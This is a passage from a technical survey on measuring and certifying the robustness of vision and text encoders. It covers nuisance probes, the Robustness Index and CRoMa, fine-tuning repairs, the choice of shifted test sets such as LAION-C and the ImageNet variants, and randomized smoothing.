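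However, the index rescales the strength of each change to run from 0 to 1, so a low score may partly reflect a severe maximum strength. The index can also hide the point at which a system fails. A head that is perfect up to half strength and at chance beyond that scores 0.75, as does one that declines steadily from perfect to chance. The full curve is therefore more useful for a certificate than its average.

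### Small edits to text

CLIP also has a text encoder, which embeds a caption or search query so that software can compare it with images. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tested seven models of this type with 190 video-search queries and about a million video frames. They made small edits to each query and compared the frame rankings before and after.

They call the disagreement between the two rankings instability. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top results. Their brittleness index then takes into account how far the edit moved the query's embedding:

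brittleness = log( instability × distance between different queries / distance moved by the edit )

Suppose two different queries are typically 0.5 apart. Adding a full stop moves one of them by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, so the ratio is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 10 and the brittleness, its natural logarithm, is 2.3. A paraphrase moves the query by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.7. Its ratio is only 1.75 and its brittleness is 0.56, even though it disturbs the ranking more.

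The experiment produced the same pattern. Paraphrasing a query or reducing it to keywords changed the rankings most, but trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation or capitalization, had the highest brittleness. Dividing by a very small distance can make a harmless edit look alarming, so the brittleness index needs to be read alongside instability.

Two models did better on both measures. One had extra training to resist changes to individual characters, and the other used a large language model as its text encoder. Neither was fully stable, and the one with the language model did poorly when queries were reduced to keywords. Tran and Rossetto suggest standardising queries before comparing them with images. A few lines of code could do this for punctuation and capitals, so the text encoder would never receive those variations.

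### What probes reveal

A probe tests whether an embedding contains a piece of information. Grisi and colleagues used a simple one that gives each tile the most common label among its 11 nearest neighbours. Across 20 pathology encoders, its accuracy was 0.93 to 0.99 for distinguishing tumour from normal tissue and 0.91 to 1.00 for identifying the hospital. Nearly all of these encoders would have looked excellent if tested only on tissue recognition.

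Encoders for ordinary photographs also retain traces of how an image was made. Ramos and colleagues trained linear probes on 47 of these encoders. With CLIP and similar models, which learn from images and captions, probes could exceed 80% accuracy at identifying an image's JPEG compression level from six options, compared with 17% for guessing.

Testing for the camera was harder, because people may use different cameras for different subjects. The researchers masked the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject, and never split a photographer's work between the training and test sets. Even so, probes on every CLIP-type model identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine makers.

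A nuisance that a probe can read from the embedding is not necessarily harmful, because the head may not use it. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) added a label for the type of image (such as photograph or sketch) to a trained classifier's embedding and gave the new numbers no influence on the head. On one dataset, a probe's accuracy at identifying the type of image rose from 0.667 to 1.000, while all the classifier's predictions stayed the same.

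He also trained networks on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the water or land background is a nuisance. The five training methods had similar overall accuracy, between 87.7% and 89.0%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately. The figures are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy.

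| Training method | Background probe | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.7% | 59.0% ± 11.7 |
| Narrow embedding (bottleneck) | 82.1% | 55.2% ± 8.4 |
| Noisy, compressed embedding (variational bottleneck) | 85.5% | 54.5% ± 7.8 |
| Penalty for movement between altered copies | 89.3% | 63.1% ± 11.9 |
| Grouping images of the same class (contrastive) | 89.3% | 60.0% ± 7.6 |

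The two methods that made the background harder to read had the lowest worst-group accuracy. Results varied so much between runs that this order could easily change, but the experiment gives no sign that hiding the background helped.

Ebbert and Della Corte found something similar in pathology. HistoEncoder, an encoder trained on prostate tissue, made it easiest to identify which slide a tile came from (90.3% accuracy), but it also had the best accuracy on unseen slides (59.7%). Nine slides from one hospital are too few to rank encoders with confidence, but rejecting HistoEncoder because its features reveal the slide would have been a mistake.

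### When class and nuisance compete

A nuisance is harmful when it makes samples of different classes look alike. Ramos and colleagues tested this by giving each test photograph its own set of labelled photographs and classifying it by its nearest neighbours in that set. In the hardest version, labelled photographs of the wrong classes had the same JPEG compression level as the test photograph, while those of the right class had a different level. Accuracy fell markedly for CLIP-type models and for some networks trained on labelled images. It fell least for models trained on images alone, such as DINOv2.

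Accuracy was usually only slightly below normal when all the labelled photographs had the same compression level and only the test photograph differed. Robustness tests commonly use this setup, but it does not reveal the problem because the mismatch affects right and wrong classes equally.

The paired photographs gave the same result for cameras. The task was to take one photograph of an object as the query and find the other photograph of that object in a collection. All 47 encoders did worse when the non-matching photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder's retrieval could fall from near-perfect to below 85% for this reason alone.

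The likely explanation is that image-only training uses heavily altered copies of each photograph, while CLIP's training does not. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without these alterations, the alterations reduced the traces.

#### The Robustness Index

In pathology, the usual measure of this competition is the Robustness Index, which has two versions on different scales. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced it as a ratio. They take the 50 nearest neighbours of every sample and divide the number that share the sample's class by the number that share its hospital. PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, counts only the informative neighbours:

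index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours from the same class but a different hospital, and OS is the number from a different class but the same hospital.

Suppose the 50 neighbours of a tumour tile from hospital A are 30 tumour tiles from A, 6 tumour tiles from B, 10 healthy tiles from A and 4 healthy tiles from B. The original index is (30 + 6) / (30 + 10) = 0.9, and PathoROB's is 6 / (6 + 10) = 0.375. Both values show that the hospital dominates, because they are below their break-even points of 1 and 0.5 respectively. On PathoROB's scale, 0.9 would be an excellent result, so a reader who mixed up the scales would misread the original index.

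On the original scale, Virchow2 was the only one of ten encoders to score above 1, with 1.2. De Jong and colleagues also looked at which neighbours caused misclassifications. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. For the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

PathoROB's index excludes neighbours that share both a tile's class and its hospital, although most of a tile's nearest neighbours do. Grisi and colleagues measured the effect on Camelyon. With 11 neighbours per tile, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, depending on the encoder. Two encoders could therefore get scores based on largely different tiles. The index also doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are, and it gives no score for an individual sample.

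#### A margin for each sample

Grisi and colleagues propose the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa, which scores every sample. It uses the cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), and searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each informative type:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest samples of the same class from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest samples of other classes from the same hospital. The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the same-class samples are closer on average and negative if the same-hospital samples are.

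Take an invented tumour tile from hospital A. Its five nearest tumour tiles from hospital B are at distances 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, so d_SO = 0.24. Its five nearest healthy tiles from hospital A are at 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20, so d_OS = 0.16. Then

CRoMa = (0.16 − 0.24) / (0.16 + 0.24) = −0.20

The healthy tiles from its own hospital are only two-thirds as far away as the tumours from the other hospital. Doubling all the distances would leave the margin unchanged, so an encoder cannot increase its margin just by spreading its embeddings more widely.

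The median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across the 20 encoders. It was positive for 13 and negative for seven. The table shows six of them.

| Encoder | Class probe | Hospital probe | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below 0 | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
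| Midnight-12k | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well but are at opposite ends of the CRoMa range. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, yet CONCH has nearly twice as many tiles for which the hospital dominates. The worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin for all 20 encoders.

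The encoders ranked similarly on two other tissue collections, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between collections. Margins were generally higher on these two, but the worst tenth was still negative for every encoder. Midnight-12k rose from seventh place on Camelyon to first on both. One of the two came from TCGA, the public archive that supplied all of Midnight-12k's training images, which may have raised its rank there.

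#### From the margin to a classifier's losses

To find out whether low margins lead to worse classifiers, Grisi and colleagues trained linear heads on datasets in which the link between class and hospital ranged from absent to complete. They then tested them on balanced data. They measured each loss in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a fall from 95% to 79.2% on a two-class task is a 35% loss.

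Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other two collections. It was weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, for hospitals absent from the training data, probably because new hospitals bring other difficulties. These correlations can help someone choose between encoders, but they don't limit how much accuracy a particular head might lose.

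The Robustness Index predicted the losses on balanced data about as well as CRoMa did, and the hospital probe ranked the encoders almost identically to CRoMa, with a correlation of −0.94. The simpler measures may be enough for choosing an encoder. CRoMa's advantage is that it identifies the samples at risk, which a hospital could check for a common cause, such as a rare type of tumour.

The hospital probe closely matches CRoMa, and the Waterbirds results probably differ because they came from a different type of probe. The hospital probe was a nearest-neighbour probe, which succeeds when the nuisance determines which embeddings lie close together, and CRoMa measures the same thing. The Waterbirds probe was linear, so it can detect a faint trace of the nuisance that hardly affects distances. It makes sense to run both types and to worry more about a nuisance that the nearest-neighbour probe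 detects.

All these measures need labels for the nuisance, so they can't detect one that nobody has listed. Yajnik and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They sort each class's embeddings into five clusters, train a head on four groups of clusters, and test it on the remaining group. The average AUC was lower than with an ordinary random split, by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. Clusters may reflect real differences in tissue as well as nuisances, so a large drop is a reason to look at the images but doesn't establish the cause. On the second dataset, the random split also put tiles from the same patients in both training and test data, which inflated its AUC.

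### Repairing an encoder by fine-tuning

If an encoder fails these tests, its owner can train it further. Liu and colleagues did this for a CLIP encoder with 20,000 unlabelled photographs. If f is the original encoder and f′ the new one, the training minimises the average of

−cos(f′(x), f′(P(x, k))) − λ · cos(f(x), f′(x))

The first term rewards the new encoder for giving an image and its edited copy similar embeddings. The second rewards it for staying close to the original encoder, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The only edit in this experiment was JPEG compression.

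| Setting | DivergenceRadius | Zero-shot accuracy on unedited images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| λ = 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| λ = 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

With λ = 1, the radius shrank by over a quarter and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. With λ = 0, the encoder became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy was close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It may have given nearly every image the same embedding, or the image embeddings may have drifted away from those of the class names. In the second case, a newly trained head might recover some of the lost accuracy.

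Filiot and colleagues report larger gains in pathology. They fine-tuned ten encoders to resist differences in scanner and stain. Every encoder's PathoROB index rose, and the average went from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81, and its embeddings now clustered by tissue instead of by hospital, even though the fine-tuning used no data from the hospitals in that test. H-Optimus-0 became better at finding the same patch of tissue in images from other scanners, with average precision rising from 0.91 to 0.99. A useless encoder would be unlikely to score well on that test, because the wrong answers include neighbouring patches that look almost identical.

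Performance on other tasks mostly improved as well:

- The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, with gains for all ten encoders.
- The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. It fell for one encoder, GenBio-PathFM, from 0.420 to 0.418.
- On THUNDER, a benchmark that adds up an encoder's rank on six measures, eight encoders improved, one stayed level, and one, H0-mini, got slightly worse.

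The accuracy of linear heads on THUNDER fell for four of the ten encoders, including UNI2-h (from 86.3% to 85.5%) and H0-mini (from 83.5% to 82.4%), although the paper concludes that there was no trade-off. UNI2-h's overall THUNDER score still rose, because its confidence estimates became more accurate and it resisted deliberate attacks better. The losses are small, but someone who plans to train linear heads should check linear-head accuracy separately from the overall score.

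The researchers work for Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned encoders, so an independent replication would be valuable. They also note that the Robustness Index doesn't directly measure how well a task-specific head performs under a shift. Fine-tuning did not bring every encoder above the break-even point of 0.5; the original Phikon still scored only 0.24 on Camelyon.

Fine-tuning produces a new encoder, so any certificate for the old weights no longer applies, and every head trained on the old embeddings needs at least a new test. The second term in Liu and colleagues' method should make this easier because it keeps the new embeddings near the old ones.

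Users who can't change the encoder can retrain what comes after it. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four frozen chest X-ray encoders under noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and two kinds of deliberate attack. Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered images fell as low as 0.33, and AUC dropped by up to 0.12. They then added a small network between the encoder and the classifier and trained it on both clean and altered X-rays. The network's outputs for clean and altered versions of the same image had a similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case, and AUC on altered images improved for most encoders, by as much as 0.10.

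The small network was trained on the same types of alteration used in the test, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. An alternative method, trained only on clean images, replaced parts of each embedding with the nearest entry in a learned list. It did worse on altered images for all four encoders. The encoder's own embeddings remain as unstable as before, so another team that uses the same encoder has to correct them itself.

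## Choosing shifted test data for encoders trained on web-scale data

A test set is shifted only relative to the data an encoder was trained on. Sketches are new to an encoder trained only on photographs, but one trained on a large sample of the web has probably seen many. A high score on a well-known "shifted" test set may therefore be weak evidence of how well the encoder will handle images unlike its training data.

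### When the training data already contains the shift

ImageNet-C applies common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths. These corruptions were a real shift for networks trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage. Training an encoder on such data therefore exposes it to blurry and noisy photographs before it is tested on ImageNet-C.

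One way to look for overlap is to find each test image's nearest neighbour in the training data. For a test image t, a training set D and an encoder f, the similarity is

s(t) = max over x in D of cos(f(t), f(x))

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-duplicates in the training data explain CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest neighbour in the training data had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a copy. They then removed the 8.3 million training images that were closer to a test sketch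 than any ImageNet image was, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, so near-duplicates explained little of that accuracy.

But removing close copies leaves all the other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), that at least 6.4% of the images in an earlier pruned training set were still renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained new CLIP models on sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned-up collections of photographs and renditions.

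| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

A model that had never trained on renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the ordinary model. The models were small, but the relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. An overlap check should therefore look for training images of the same type as the test images, as well as for copies.

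Outsiders often can't run either check. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), DINOv2's developers removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images from its training data, but DINOv3's documentation describes no such step and doesn't list the datasets that guided its image collection. *OODBench* (2026) offers a statistical alternative for open vision-language models. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of them have training data that overlaps by no more than 5% with one of its sets of unusual images.

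### LAION-C's artificial distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that are unlikely to appear even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping figures.
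- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of alternate squares in a grid.

The benchmark uses distortions selected from a larger pool because they were rare and tested an ability useful for recognising objects, such as combining information from across the image. Each distortion has five strengths, set so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to chance for either people or a standard vision transformer. The benchmark has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, so chance is about 6%.

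To check that its images were unfamiliar, the LAION-C paper measured their distance from LAION using FID, a standard measure that here compares the distributions of CLIP features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also argues that LAION-C must be more unfamiliar because models find it harder, but this is weaker evidence, since an image can be hard simply because the object is hidden. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object. However, training on the distortions raised one large model's accuracy from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 45% to 81% on mosaics, so much of the information needed to recognize the object remained under those two distortions.

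For comparison, nineteen people classified images in a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The LAION-C column averages all six distortions, three of which are also shown separately.

| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C | Glitched | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
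| EVA-02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 40.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI) | 88.3 | 57.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 22.4 |
| BEiT v2-L | 87.4 | 47.7 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Best person | – | 55.2 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

Several models beat the best people overall, but the models and the people tended to fail on different images. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models recognise objects under the stickers from the remaining background. If so, a model could score well by relying on surroundings that may change at another site. Newer systems have since replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

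LAION-C also separates models that score similarly on older tests. Two mid-sized vision transformers scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, so roughly one pair of models in six ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks.

Most of the web-trained models in this comparison were fine-tuned on ImageNet, which changed the encoder's weights, so their scores don't transfer directly to frozen encoders. Evaluating a frozen encoder requires training a head on it and running the benchmark again.

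### Frozen encoders on the ImageNet variants

*DINOv3* does give results for frozen encoders. Its developers trained a linear head on ImageNet's training photographs and tested it, unchanged, on ImageNet's variants. They ran the same test on DINOv2 and on two leading encoders trained with captions, Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2. All figures are percentage accuracies except those for ImageNet-C, which are error scores, so lower is better.

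| Test set | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected in the same way) | 79.5 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-ReaL (corrected labels) | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 81.1 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.4 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
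| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool models) | 81.7 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 84.6 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and viewpoints) | 66.4 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | 24.1 | 19.6 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 on every test, most on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. It leads the other three encoders only on ImageNet-C, which is also the least clearly shifted test.

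Progress on the ImageNet variants did not carry over to scenes where objects appear without their usual neighbours. *Stranger Things* (2026) measures how much worse models do on these scenes. With a frozen encoder and an ordinary linear head, the gap between the most and least typical scenes grew from 19.3 points for the original DINO to 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for a mid-sized DINOv3. Training the head on images with objects pasted into new scenes reduced DINOv3's gap to 6.0. Training the encoder on such images as well removed the gap, which suggests that the remaining 6.0 points come from the frozen features.

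### Effective robustness

A better model usually scores higher on both ordinary and shifted data, so a high shifted score may only reflect high accuracy in general. Effective robustness tries to separate the two. Researchers take a set of baseline models, plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its shifted accuracy exceeds the line's prediction:

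effective robustness = A_shifted − Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(A_ordinary))

Here a and b are the intercept and slope of the line, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Transforming accuracies with Φ⁻¹ usually makes the relationship closer to linear.

The CLIP model retrained without the images closest to the test sketches scored 68.3% on ImageNet's validation set and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. A network trained only on ImageNet with the same validation accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the CLIP model's effective robustness was about 31 percentage points.

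That figure depends on the baseline. The ImageNet networks had been trained on hardly any sketches, while the CLIP model had been trained on millions of renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on photographs alone, its effective robustness fell sharply on renditions but stayed the same on new kinds of photograph. Effective robustness can therefore measure a model's exposure to a shift during training as well as its ability to generalize to that shift.

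Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, used effective robustness to find out which shifts pre-training helps with. They fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet against it. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

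Their explanation is that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the task's own training data, but doesn't correct biases in that data. They proved a simple version for logistic regression. Suppose the task's training inputs all lie in a subspace W, and training starts from weights w₀. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent ends at

w = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

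where w* depends only on the task's data. Pre-training changes w₀, so it can affect predictions for inputs outside W but not for those inside it.

For example, suppose most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Pre-training might help with photographs taken at night, which would be a new kind of input. But outdoor cats would already appear in the training photographs, though rarely, and pre-training would do little to stop the model from using the background as a clue. In experiments with altered ImageNet photographs, pre-trained models were more robust to upside-down images and unfamiliar colour tints, but not to a tint that had been a misleading clue to the class during training.

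ImageNet-V2 fits this pattern less well. Pre-training helped very little even on the V2 photographs that looked least like ImageNet, perhaps because V2 contains harder examples rather than new kinds of image. Similarly, DINOv3 later improved on DINOv2 by 10.0 points on ImageNet-R but by only 1.9 on V2.

Biases in a task's data are often easier to fix in that data than in the encoder. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model to recognise blond hair using just 64 pictures of women, half of them edited copies in which only the hair colour differed. This made the model more robust than fine-tuning it on a large collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men were blond.

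Pre-training images don't always have to resemble the task. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen et al., 2023) tested models on wildlife photographs from cameras that supplied none of the training images. Pre-training on pictures of objects gave about as much effective robustness as pre-training on animals, and the number of pre-training images mattered most.

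### Mild and severe shifts

Most benchmarks test a shift at only a few strengths, but results at one strength may not predict results at the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness. The table compares ordinary training with one of these methods, spectral decoupling, using the networks that did best at noise level 4.

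| Noise level | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 92.4% |
| 6 | 54.8% | 76.5% |

A test that stopped at level 4 would have shown almost no difference between them. The difference becomes clear only at higher noise levels, probably because some networks rely on small local details, which stay useful until the noise overwhelms them.

Robustness to a severe shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one. Adding strongly rotated digits to the training data did not reliably improve results on slightly rotated ones, and could worsen them at the mildest angles. But training on severe noise did improve results at milder noise levels.

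Frozen encoders can be fragile too. A linear head on a frozen CLIP network matched a small network trained from scratch on clean digits, but fell more than 40 points behind at the first noise level. Li, Hong and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise was rare in CLIP's training data. LAION does contain noisy photographs, but OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection, and training on noisy photographs may not prepare an encoder for noisy digits. ImageNet-C's corruptions can still be a shift when the task is unusual.

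### When better ordinary accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

Effective robustness assumes that accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data rise together, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The pattern is common but not universal, as *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) shows. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that it can fail when a model uses nuisance features to memorise wrong labels.

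In one experiment, more than 400 networks were trained to classify satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the answer. When half of the images received random label noise and the networks fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy on ordinary test data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks memorised the noise.

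They also proved a bound for linear classifiers, which is the form many heads take. It assumes that the shift leaves the useful features alone and moves the nuisance features independently, on average in a direction that lowers the classifier's score. For an input that the classifier originally labels positive,

P(the shift changes the prediction) ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ limits its random variation, and C is the highest positive score. The bound applies when C is at most kτγ.

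If τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 0.5 and C = 2, then with 50 nuisance features Γ = 1, and the prediction changes with a probability of at least 63%. With 100 nuisance features, Γ = 18 and the prediction is almost certain to change. A head trained on thousands of embedding values and a few hundred imperfect labels can easily memorise every label, so perfect training accuracy is a reason to check the labels.

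### A checklist for choosing test sets

1. Find out what the encoder was trained on. If its developer hasn't disclosed this, assume that it may have seen any public test set.
2. Where the training data is available, search it for near-duplicates and for other images of the same type.
3. Begin with the shifts expected at the deployment site, and reserve whole cameras, scanners or hospitals for testing.
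4. Add newly collected private images and some artificial distortions, such as those in LAION-C, that the encoder is unlikely to have seen.
5. Include familiar images in which the usual link between class and nuisance is reversed. CRoMa can show which samples are most at risk.
6. Increase each shift in small steps, beyond the strength expected in use, and report the whole curve.
7. Ask people to label a sample of the shifted images, and remove those that don't belong to the intended shift or no longer show the answer.
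8. Test the frozen encoder with the heads that will be used, and state the baseline for any effective robustness score.
9. Don't use the final test set to train a head or choose between encoders.

Good scores on every test set still don't certify robustness, because an encoder that passes at noise levels 4 and 6 could fail at level 5, and no list includes every shift that might occur at a site. Statistics can extend the results to untested shifts only if the tested shifts are a random sample, and even then a handful of test sets supports only a very weak claim. DINOv3's seven accuracies in the table above average 84%. If those test sets were independent random draws from all the shifts it might face, Hoeffding's inequality with n = 7 would subtract 46 points, so we could say with 95% confidence that its average accuracy across those shifts is at least 38%. But researchers chose the sets by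 hand, and several share the same classes, so even this weak guarantee doesn't hold.

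## Certifying an embedding against small input changes

Randomized smoothing can limit the effect of every small change to an image, including changes nobody has tested. It replaces a network's output with an average over many noisy copies of the input. Two images that differ slightly have almost the same set of noisy copies, so the average can change only gradually, whatever the network does with each copy. Researchers first used the method to certify classifiers and have since extended it to embeddings.

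### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

Suppose a classifier looks at thousands of copies of a chest X-ray, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to its pixels. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever class the original classifier chooses most often. If that class is pneumonia, and it wins a share p of the copies that is more than half, then the smoothed classifier also outputs pneumonia for every altered X-ray within a Euclidean distance of

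R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5, a share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this result and showed that no method using only p can certify a larger radius.

The proof looks for the classifier that would cope worst with a change of size d. The noisy copies of the X-ray form a cloud, and the change moves the cloud by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the two answers, and the cloud moves straight towards the wrong side. The share for pneumonia then falls to

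Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With p = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.25 leaves at least 63% of the copies classified as pneumonia. The share stays above half as long as the size of the change, d, is less than R. The argument does not depend on the network's design, so it applies to networks far too large for exact verification.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on p, the share of noisy copies assigned to that class, with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is calculated from this limit, and the procedure abstains if the limit is one half or less.

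More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with at least a given radius. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. Reaching radius 3.0 took σ = 1, which gave a certified accuracy of 12% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%.

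The best noise level also varies between images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The guarantee holds only where that choice stays constant, so the second network needs its own certificate, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation at inference.

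### From votes to vectors

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) embeds many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the embeddings, and outputs the ball's centre. It uses a ball instead of a majority vote because embeddings rarely coincide exactly.

Certifying the centre requires a radius R such that a ball of that radius around it would still contain more than half of the embeddings after any change of the stated size. The worst-case formula for classifiers gives the fraction the ball must contain before the change, which is about 84% for a change of size σ, plus a margin for sampling error. The smallest ball containing at least half of the altered image's embeddings has a radius of at most R. It must overlap the first ball, which contains more than half of the same embeddings, so the two centres are at most 2R apart.

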